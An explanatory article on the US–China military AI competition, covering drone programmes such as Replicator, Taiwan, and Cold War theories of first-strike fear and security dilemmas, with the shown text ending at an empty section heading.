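# Military AI arms races and fears of a first strike between the United States and China

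## What is the military AI race between the United States and China?

The military AI race is the competition between the armed forces of the United States and China to be faster at bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their weapons, planning and intelligence work. AI here means software that does tasks that used to need human judgement, such as recognising a tank in a photograph. Russia, Ukraine, Israel, India and several European states are investing in the same technology, but the United States and China have the world's two largest military budgets, and each prepares for a war against the other.

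Officials in both countries expect AI to decide who would win such a war. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war (called the secretary of defense until 2025), ordered every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first". In the strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), he wrote that military AI is "going to be a race for the foreseeable future". China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect the next revolution in warfare to come when militaries build AI into everything they do, according to the Pentagon's yearly assessment for Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

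### What militaries use AI for

Much of military AI does not fire weapons. The first large American project, Project Maven, began in 2017 because the US military was collecting more drone footage, satellite imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts could review. Software that picks out vehicles and buildings in such footage does the work of an intelligence analyst, and also the first part of targeting. AI systems now analyse intelligence to recommend targets for airstrikes. This is part of what soldiers call the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

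Both militaries also want to use AI for planning. One of the seven projects in Hegseth's memorandum is to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another uses AI to improve combat simulations. The PLA's central concept for fighting the United States relies on AI to sift large amounts of data quickly and find weak points in the American network of sensors, commanders and weapons. The Pentagon found that hackers with ties to the Chinese state have used AI to scout computer networks and trick people into giving them access. Much of the effort is for office work. For example, another US project gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff.

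Uncrewed vehicles (drones, boats, ground robots) attract the most attention, and three often loosely used terms describe what AI adds to them. *Automation* means that a machine carries out a fixed procedure whenever certain conditions occur. *Autonomy* means that the machine chooses its own actions in circumstances nobody scripted. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The boundary between automation and autonomy is blurry. A ship's defensive gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles follows simple rules, yet it fits that definition of an autonomous weapon. *Swarming* means that many drones coordinate with one another and need few human controllers.

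A public display of a hundred drones flying in formation is weak evidence of a swarm, because the drones may be following a script. The Pentagon judged that the uncrewed systems Chinese firms advertised in 2024 as using AI still generally needed people to pilot them remotely, program fixed targets or give them extensive instructions. US officials quoted in The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) said China was working on systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. Both governments speak of keeping human control, meaning that a person decides on the use of force, but how much involvement that requires is disputed.

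### The vocabulary of striking first

A *preemptive strike* is an attack that a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's destruction of most of Egypt's air force on the ground on 5 June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack, and such doubt is typical of preemptive strikes. A *preventive strike* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no enemy attack is imminent. The US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive. The Bush administration used the word "preemption", but it was acting against weapons that it feared Iraq might one day use or pass on.

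*First-strike advantage* is how much better a side would fare if it attacked first than if the enemy did. Suppose an air force of 100 aircraft would lose 20 in a war it started and 70 in a war that began with an enemy raid on its runways. Its first-strike advantage is 50 aircraft.

In nuclear strategy, a country has a *second-strike capability* if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, for instance from submarines that the attacker cannot find. *Counterforce* means attacks on the enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear ones, to limit that retaliation. A completely successful counterforce attack would leave the victim with no second strike, so nuclear powers hide, move and harden their missiles. China's nuclear arsenal is much smaller than America's, but Allison and Glick-Unterman judged in *The 21st Century's Great Military Rivalry* (2022) that enough of it would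 survive an attack to guarantee mutual destruction.

### Why Taiwan is the likeliest place for a war

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy that China claims as its own territory. The island lies about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast and about 10,000 kilometres from the US mainland. It is part of the First Island Chain, a line of islands running south from Japan where China's military planning is now focused. The United States has no treaty that obliges it to defend Taiwan, but it sells the island arms and leaves open whether it would fight. A war would also hurt many countries outside the fighting, because Taiwan is the world's largest maker of computer chips and about a fifth of world trade passes through the Taiwan Strait.

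American discussions of the race frequently mention 2027. The PLA has set itself goals for that year, and the Pentagon takes them to mean that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. People often misread this capability target as a date for an invasion. Mediafax's *Ce estimări au agențiile de informații americane despre un posibil atac* (2026) reported that in March 2026 US intelligence agencies assessed that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. The agencies also thought Beijing would prefer to gain control of Taiwan without force if possible.

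Missiles matter so much because of distance. China can fight from its own territory, while the United States would have to fight from a few bases in Japan and Guam, from aircraft carriers and with whatever it could bring across the Pacific. After the 1991 Gulf War showed what American precision weapons could do, China began building its own conventional missiles. It was not a party to the 1987 treaty that barred Washington and Moscow from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so it was free to build the world's largest arsenal of them. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College gives this account in The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026).

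China had 3,450 missiles of various ranges in 2025, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. They included 550 DF-26s, which can hit bases on land or carriers at sea and can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, according to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*. In 1996, the United States responded to Chinese missile tests near Taiwan by sending two carriers, and China backed down. Allison and Glick-Unterman think this is very unlikely to happen again, because China could now sink carriers that came so close.

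American planners worry that Chinese strikes in the first hours of a war could leave them with too few forces. The strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (2,800 to 3,700 kilometres), far enough to hit the bases in Japan and Guam, and aircraft are easiest to destroy while they are parked. Allison and Glick-Unterman expected that a Chinese attack on Taiwan would probably succeed before the United States could move enough forces into the region to affect the outcome.

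China has a similar problem. To invade, it would have to load troops onto ships in a limited number of ports and then get them across open water. The Pentagon believes the PLA almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft it would currently need to carry out a large-scale landing, so losing transports early would seriously weaken an invasion. This helps explain why Beijing objected when the United States placed medium-range and anti-ship missiles in the Philippines in 2024. The Pentagon also reads the PLA's strategy of "active defense" as defensive in its overall aims but open to preemptive attacks within a campaign.

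Drones add to both sides' worries. They are cheap enough to lose in large numbers, and many don't need runways, which missiles could crater. Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, used remote-controlled boats to restrict the movements of Russia's Black Sea fleet. Drones could pose a similar threat to Chinese forces crossing the strait to invade Taiwan and to American ships coming to defend it.

### From the third offset to late 2026

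Accounts of the American side of the competition usually begin in 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the "third offset". The United States had twice before used technology to offset an enemy's numbers, first with nuclear weapons and then with precision weapons and stealth aircraft. Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work, hoped that robotics and autonomy would do the same against the growing Chinese and Russian arsenals. In 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in Zhuhai.

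Much of the race began in 2017. That April, the Pentagon set up Project Maven with Google as a partner. In July, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. China's leader, Xi Jinping, also took charge of the body that carries out "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing private companies and universities into military work. The United States had more trouble with its private sector. Google withdrew from Maven after its employees protested, and the data firm Palantir took over the work in 2019.

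That same year a Chinese defence white paper described warfare as moving towards "intelligentized" forms. The PLA sees intelligentization as the last of three stages. Mechanization gave armies engines and armour, informatization connected them through sensors and networks, and intelligentization is meant to add AI throughout. The PLA's goals for 2027 include pursuing all three together.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave both militaries a war to study, in which small drones became more lethal than artillery in some sectors. That October, the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI. By September 2025, China was parading drones designed to fly into battle alongside crewed fighter jets. US officials pressed American companies to respond, and in March 2026 the weapons start-up Anduril began making a similar aircraft in Ohio, three months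 ahead of schedule. US forces used Maven in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Diplomacy has moved more slowly, although Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

### Is it an arms race?

Many specialists question the phrase "AI arms race", which Hegseth's memorandum uses without qualification. The fullest case against it is Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which tests the phrase against a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace defines an arms race as two or more rivals increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 25 percent. Spending on military AI was far too small to meet this definition. One estimate put US defence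 spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

That figure is out of date. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, and President Trump has asked Congress for $1.5 trillion in total military spending, according to Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year*. If Congress agrees, American spending will grow far faster than Wallace's threshold, though AI would account for only a small part of it. China's announced military budget rose 5.2 percent after inflation in 2024, which is close to normal.

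But few outsiders trust the announced budget. For 2022, The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around* compares the official figure of $230 billion with a Pentagon estimate of roughly $450 billion and a think-tank estimate of $711 billion. These figures differ too much for anyone to run Wallace's test properly. Spending on military AI is even harder to count, because both countries classify much of it and scatter the rest across other programmes.

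A second objection is that AI is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, compares it to electricity and says "we don't talk about an electricity arms race". Most of the money in AI comes from companies that sell software to the public. The objection is fair for AI as a whole but less persuasive for drones that choose their own targets, which are plainly arms.

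Nobody can say which country is ahead. After the parade in Beijing, Pentagon officials concluded that their programme for uncrewed combat aircraft lagged behind China's. A few months later, Hegseth wrote about building on America's lead. Both could be right, since the officials were judging one type of aircraft and Hegseth was describing the use of AI across a whole military. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds that the available statistics on AI lean towards a US lead, but that carefully selected statistics could support almost any story.

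Scharre prefers the term *security dilemma*, which describes how steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Work, Hagel's deputy, illustrated this when he asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. A military can feel such pressure to automate while its budget stays flat, so the term fits the evidence better than Wallace's definition does.

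Calling the contest a race may itself affect how governments behave. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest has no finish line and that a lead seldom lasts, because rivals copy advances in AI within months. They fear that governments that believe in a race will create one, as each side takes the other's faster spending as a sign of hostile intent. This fear has some basis. Hegseth cited the race when he told his department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. But the rivalry began long before anyone in Washington talked about an AI race. In the early 1990s, China began building the missiles that now threaten American bases.

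## How can fear of being struck first drive an arms build-up?

A government that fears a surprise attack can buy weapons that would survive one, or weapons that would destroy the attacker's forces before they leave their bases. Its rival often can't tell which kind it is buying, so the rival arms as well. Economists and political scientists developed this theory during the Cold War, mostly with American and Soviet nuclear forces in mind.

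### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may think so. Both therefore have a reason to shoot first in self-defence.

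Schelling tried to model whether fear of being struck first feeds on itself, with each round of "he thinks that I think" adding to the danger, and found that it doesn't between two players who calculate coolly and know the basic risks. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. He then gave each player some chance of attacking without good reason, through error or madness. If that chance is 20 percent for both, both hold back. If it is above 50 percent for one of them, the other attacks to forestall it, the first foresees this, and both attack. In neither case does fear of the other's fear add to the danger.

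The spiral returned when Schelling assumed that his players could make mistakes. Two nervous people with guns make each other more nervous. Governments can behave the same way even if their leaders are calm, because they rely on warning systems that can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more afraid will tell its operators to demand less proof of an attack. They will then miss fewer bombers but raise more false alarms, and a false alarm could set off a real attack. That puts the enemy in more danger, so it demands less proof too. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems, but an agreement is hard to enforce because neither can see the other's instructions to its operators.

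### When does striking first pay?

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the decision to a formula. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US military. Let P be what peace is worth to a country, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the enemy does. Let q be the chance, in its own estimate, that the enemy will attack. If the country waits, it can expect (1 − q)P + qS on average. If it strikes, it gets F. Striking is therefore the better choice when

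q > (P − F) / (P − S)

Ellsberg called the right-hand side the "critical risk". Suppose that peace is worth 0, striking first −60 and being struck first −100. War is a disaster either way, so attacking makes sense only if the country puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60/100, or 0.6. Now suppose the enemy acquires faster weapons, which would destroy more of the country's forces before they could respond, and S falls to −200. The threshold drops to 60/200, or 0.3, because waiting has become more dangerous, even though the country is no more aggressive and striking first is as bad as before.

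| Situation | P | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
| Enemy gets faster weapons | 0 | −60 | −200 | 0.30 |
| Country protects its forces | 0 | −60 | −75 | 0.80 |
| Peace starts to look worse | −30 | −60 | −100 | 0.43 |

The last row is relevant to Taiwan. If leaders in Beijing believed that continued peace meant losing the island permanently, P would fall, and less fear of an American attack would be enough to make striking first look sensible.

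The thresholds of two countries can interact. Say both have a threshold of 0.3, and each puts the chance of an attack by the other at 0.2. After a radar fault, the first country raises its estimate to 0.25. It still prefers to wait, but it moves its aircraft to other airfields and puts its missile crews on alert. The second country cannot tell whether these are precautions or preparations for an attack, so it raises its own estimate to 0.35 and now prefers to strike. The first country can work this out, so its estimate rises well above 0.3 and it prefers to strike too. Had both thresholds been 0.6, the same radar fault would have caused alarm but not led either country to prefer striking. Ellsberg suspected that Schelling's spiral matters most when both thresholds are low.

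The model allows only two choices, an all-out attack or waiting, while a real government could also send an envoy, evacuate its cities or make a smaller attack. It treats the government as one person with settled values. In this simple form, it assumes that striking first gives the same result whether or not the enemy's weapons are already on their way. Nobody can observe q, and leaders don't calculate it. Ellsberg thought the model was good only for asking useful questions and for a first test of other people's answers.

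### Why countries that want peace still arm

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined what this fear does in the years before any crisis. He compared states to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather have the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit is better off chasing one himself. States also face the security dilemma, in which the means one state uses to protect itself can threaten another. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

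Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse at some times than at others, partly because attacking is sometimes easier than defending. He separated two effects of this, the first on arms spending. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a country can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, the rival's next step is smaller still, and the race dies down. If defence costs more than attack, each reply has to be bigger than the last. The second effect is that when moving first brings a large advantage, a crisis can turn into a war before diplomats have time to act.

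Beliefs matter as much as weapons. In 1914, Europe's generals expected the side that attacked first to break up the enemy's mobilization and win quickly, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis thought that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches, and nobody would have feared letting the other side move first.

He also asked whether a country can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, peaceful states can recognise each other, and a build-up of offensive weapons gives early warning of an aggressor. Forts are clearly defensive because they cannot advance, while other weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. Short range is a better, though not certain, sign of peaceful intentions.

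In 1922, Japan and the United States made an agreement along these lines about the western Pacific. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet would be too weak to win far from home, and America's would have no strong bases from which to attack Japan. Drones would be harder to limit to defense in this way. A drone that can sink landing craft off a Taiwanese beach can also sink them in the Chinese port where they load, if it has the range. Outsiders can estimate a drone's range, but they can't see how well its software chooses targets.

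### Why rivals don't just make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treated the fact that wars happen anyway as the central puzzle. He objected that accounts of the security dilemma seldom explain why frightened states fail to negotiate, and he found two main reasons for this failure.

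Each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and each has reason to bluff, so the other has little reason to believe what it says. Sometimes telling the truth would also weaken a side militarily. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew that its army was much better than Russia believed. If Russia had known this, it might have offered concessions. But Japan could not have convinced Russia without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made its first attack less effective.

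The other reason is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. Fearon compared them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. How much this matters depends on the advantage of striking first. Suppose that two countries dispute a territory, that war would cost each of them 15 percent of its value, and that each has a 60 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 percent chance if it waits. Attacking is then worth 60 minus 15 percent of the territory to each country, so each will keep the peace only if it has at least 45 percent. Any division between 45–55 and 55–45 will hold. If new weapons raise the attacker's chance to 70 percent, each country needs at least 55 percent to stay at peace, which is impossible because the two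 shares would total 110 percent. In general, no peaceful division is stable once striking first raises a country's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the value in dispute.

Fearon did not think wars usually start this way. Even the leaders of 1914, who greatly overestimated the advantage of striking first, had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought that a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, because there are fewer settlements under which neither side would gain by attacking. He considered fear of a rival's future strength a more common cause of war. That fear leads to preventive strikes and could in principle lead one country to attack the other's AI programme. Powell (2006) argued that both motives work through the same mechanism, because in each case a state cannot credibly promise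 not to use a temporary advantage.

### From fear in a crisis to weapons in peacetime

A government has little control over whether its rival will attack, but it can spend money to make an attack less damaging, which raises S in Ellsberg's terms. Most of the four common ways to do this also threaten the rival.

*Hardening* means putting aircraft in concrete shelters and missiles in underground silos. Jervis counted the hardening of missile sites as purely defensive because it does nothing to help a first strike. But concrete fails against a weapon that is accurate enough, and then a country has to hide its forces or keep them moving, which leads to *dispersal*. Aircraft are harder to destroy on thirty airfields than on three. But airfields closer to the enemy also bring more of its bases within range. And when a country hides its launchers, its rival has to guess how many there are.

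*Automation* lets weapons keep fighting after an attack has killed their commanders or cut their radio links. The same software would let a country start a large attack with fewer people and less visible preparation. *Speed* is the most troubling of the four. A force that can launch within minutes may escape destruction on the ground, but it can also carry out a surprise attack just as quickly. The rival loses warning time, its own threshold for launching falls, and it has the same reasons to buy faster weapons, so the build-up can continue even if neither government plans an attack.

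Ellsberg gave an example of weapons that would have made their owner less safe. American officials were considering placing unprotected missiles in Europe to strengthen deterrence. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack, so they would have done little to deter one. But they would have been very effective in an American first strike, so they would have made both countries more willing to strike first. Missile submarines had the opposite effect because they were hard to find, so their owner lost little by waiting. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling asked for forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

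Schelling thought that larger arsenals could sometimes be safer. Suppose a country can retaliate effectively only if at least 100 of its missiles survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country owns 200 missiles, the enemy needs a little over 200 to disarm it. If it owns 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. When both sides have large arsenals, neither has to panic if it falls a little behind. This calculation assumes one warhead per missile and an attacker who fires everything at once, and it may not apply to drone swarms.

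### What AI does to the fear

The theory depends on what each side believes about the other's forces, and AI makes those beliefs less reliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that planes and missiles are easy to count, unlike AI. Tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore judge the same balance of power differently, and may go to war because both expect to win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had broken into its systems. The paper is mainly about AI far more capable than people, but current AI is also hard to measure, and American officials already disagree about whether their own country is ahead.

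Fearon's point about private information applies more strongly to military AI than to missiles. A country can parade a missile to impress its rival, but a parade shows little about targeting software, and a convincing demonstration of the software might teach the rival how to defeat it. As with Japan in 1904, the side with the better weapon may have to choose between deterring an attack and keeping its advantage.

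Rendall and colleagues also consider the fear that AI could find a country's hidden missiles and submarines and so make a disarming first strike possible. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could prevent this even if the attacker had superintelligence. They reply that unjustified worries could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". The formula supports this, because a government that believes the enemy's new software has lowered S from −100 to −200 has a threshold of 0.3 even if the software doesn't work. But they describe what could happen in a crisis, and have no example of AI causing one to escalate.

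Uncertainty could also make leaders more careful. Fearon noted that weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely can reduce the appeal of war for states that care most about survival. Untested AI weapons may be of this kind, since a general who orders a surprise attack with them cannot be sure they will work. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might help countries monitor each other and make fewer errors of judgement. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether leaders fear their own weapons failing more than they fear the enemy's working.

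### How often does this fear lead to war?

Wars that start from fear of an imminent attack are rare. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, identified only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter argued that the political damage from attacking first holds leaders back. In July 1914, even Germany's chancellor worried that his country would look like the aggressor. Either side in a war over Taiwan would have a similar worry, because the United States would need bases in Japan, and Japan would be less willing to help a country that had fired first.

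*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, about 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars (19 to 33 percent, depending on the classification), but it counts preventive wars together with preemptive ones. If most of the wars it counts were preventive, as Fearon would expect, the two results are compatible.

Reiter's finding is a good reason to doubt that fear alone would turn a crisis between the United States and China into a war. It is weaker evidence about arms build-ups, which can go on for decades without a war. The Soviet Union and the United States both feared a surprise attack and built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but neither attacked the other. Some of that restraint may even have come from the build-up itself, since submarines and hardened silos made a first strike pointless.

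Scholars also disagree about whether arms races cause wars. Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 serious disputes between countries in an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Critics objected that he had counted the two world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. When Paul Diehl recounted in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his sample had started without such a build-up. Any remaining link is hard to interpret because countries that expect a war have good reason to arm for it.

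Jervis believed that nuclear weapons had removed much of the danger. If both countries can retaliate after any attack, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to match every missile the other builds. This is somewhat reassuring about the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals, as long as both can survive a first strike. It is less reassuring about the conventional forces around Taiwan, because a side with parked aircraft and loaded troopships would lose a great deal by waiting to be attacked.

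## Does fear of the other side explain what each country has built?

Fear of the other side explains only part of what each country has built. Each military has borrowed the other's ideas, and the United States has hurried at least once after seeing Chinese hardware. But officials in both countries talk mostly about falling behind and much less about being hit first. Both countries also had other reasons to buy drones, above all the war in Ukraine.

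### The parade and the Fury

On 3 September 2025, China held a military parade in Beijing to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War. The PLA showed several models of drone designed to fly into battle with crewed fighter jets. These drones can carry extra missiles or scout ahead, and no pilot dies if the enemy shoots one down.

Pentagon officials then judged that their own programme was lagging, according to three unnamed defence and intelligence officials cited in *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, New York Times, April 2026). One defence official said that Anduril began making a similar drone, the Fury, three months early as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

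This is the clearest case of one country reacting to the other, but the reaction was small. The US Air Force had chosen Anduril to develop the Fury in April 2024, and Anduril had announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, months before the parade. The parade may have sped up an existing programme by three months. It is also hard to say who was reacting to whom. In 2021, a Chinese state company exhibited the FH-97, a drone that closely resembled the Valkyrie, an American drone first flown in 2019.

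Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told reporters that Russia, China and the United States are building AI weapons for "mutually assured destruction". The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because an enemy could destroy Anduril's parked Fury drones in a first strike.

### What the United States has bought

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in the air, at sea and elsewhere within two years. She said China's biggest advantage was mass and promised to counter it "with mass of our own", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the plan was meant to deter an invasion of Taiwan.

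Hicks later wrote a history of the programme with her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) gives China's rapid military advance as one motive and the Pentagon's slowness as another. An early name for the plan was "Trojan Horse". Hicks's staff hoped that delivering one kind of weapon quickly would persuade the rest of the department to accept wider reforms. They chose drones because the armed services had resisted them for decades, and because Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war against China, wanted more of them soon.

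The Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands, by the August 2025 deadline, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Aviation Today (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had run the programme until that summer, said thousands more were on contract and called the result "sort of, mission accomplished". The Pentagon would not discuss numbers with DefenseScoop for *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). Even Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, don't know whether the programme met its goal on time.

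Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years, a small sum for the Pentagon. Its output was also small by wartime standards. Observers thought Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month, so it could have used up several hundred in a few days.

Harvard's Belfer Center, where Hicks now works, published *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study that supported Replicator but expected it to make the security dilemma worse. The study argued that China would respond with more drones of its own and more defences against American ones. Such a race could favour Beijing, which has more factories, lower costs and the world's strongest commercial drone industry. The study also put the fully autonomous weapons that would matter most around Taiwan at least five years away. It judged that American leaders probably wouldn't use them against a blockade, which it considered China's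 most likely strategy.

The prediction about China's response is plausible but hard to confirm. The 2025 parade included lasers and microwave weapons for destroying drones, but any army that had watched the war in Ukraine would have wanted those even without Replicator.

The Trump administration continued the work under other names. In August 2025, Hegseth made a new task force responsible for defence against small drones. Responsibility for attack drones went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new division of Special Operations Command. That November, the Army said it wanted to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. In mid-2026, Hegseth put the task force, DAWG and the Pentagon's technology scouts under a single manager, according to Marine Corps Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

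Budget requests grew much faster than deliveries. The earlier request for autonomous systems was $13 billion. In April 2026, the detailed budget for fiscal year 2027 included a $53.6 billion request for DAWG alone, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*.

That comparison makes the increase look larger than it is, because the new figure combines drone spending from across the armed forces. The total for drones and defences against them is a better guide. Edwards (2026), in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*, puts it at more than $74 billion, three times the previous year's spending. The Pentagon could also take up to five years to spend DAWG's share.

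The House Appropriations Committee put only $1 billion for DAWG into its regular spending bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The administration wanted to pay for much of the rest of its request through a separate $350 billion bill, which Mitch McConnell, the senator in charge of defence appropriations, called "not an option". *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was ready to give up some expensive conventional weapons to protect the drones if that bill failed. The request is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not of what the United States has built.

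On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would develop drones and robots for all the armed services and train people to use them. It would be the first new command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for the command is 1 October 2027. Until then, a small team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it and try out a new way of buying weapons, in which soldiers and engineers test and change them together.

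The command is still a plan. The president can create it without a vote in Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Congress may also have to pass a law to give it the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar robotics command with narrower powers.

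### What China has bought and shown

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that careful study of American programmes had helped shape the PLA's early thinking about AI. In its 2019 defence white paper, China admitted that the PLA was far behind the world's leading militaries and warned that new technology could take the country by surprise and leave it a generation behind. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China, the PLA still measures its plans and weapons against the United States, which it calls the "strong enemy".

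Purchasing records show some of what the PLA does with these ideas. Margarita Konaev of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the AI purchases that the American and Chinese militaries made public between April and November 2020. Both militaries focused on autonomous vehicles and on AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study of PLA contracts from the same months, estimated that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Neither study could include secret contracts, which may be the most important.

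The similarity between the two countries' military AI in 2020 is some evidence that each was reacting to the other. The war in Ukraine can't explain it, because Russia's full-scale invasion didn't begin until 2022. But the state of the technology may explain it just as well. In 2020, AI was good at recognising objects in pictures and getting better at steering vehicles, so any rich military would have bought it for those jobs.

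China's public displays are harder to interpret. At the 2016 Zhuhai air show, the company that flew 67 drones together also showed an animated film of the drones destroying a missile launcher. The 2025 Beijing parade included large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots as well as the combat drones. A parade can show that a machine exists, but not how many the PLA has.

### How China describes American intentions

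Chinese officials present the United States as the side driving the competition. In the 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused Washington of seeking absolute military superiority. In 2026, when American reporters asked about AI weapons, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China had proposed international rules for military AI and wanted "a prudent and responsible attitude" towards it.

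Chinese commentators at first mocked Replicator. Hicks and Sherman collected reactions that included "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Commentators who really believed this had little reason to fear it. About a year after the announcement, a military channel of Chinese state television broadcast a half-hour programme on the American "conspiracy" behind Replicator, with the text of Hicks's speech on screen. Hicks and Sherman concluded that their words had "touched a nerve". They may be right, but the programme was made for a Chinese audience and is poor evidence of what PLA commanders believed.

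Hicks wanted Chinese leaders to pay attention, so her staff worked with intelligence experts on language that would have the right effect on the PLA. She said she wanted China's leaders to wake up each day, consider the risks of aggression and decide that "today is not the day". The Pentagon also kept most of Replicator's weapons secret so that the PLA would not know exactly what it faced. This may help deter an invasion, but a cautious Chinese planner will assume that the United States has a lot of drones.

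### Other reasons to build drones

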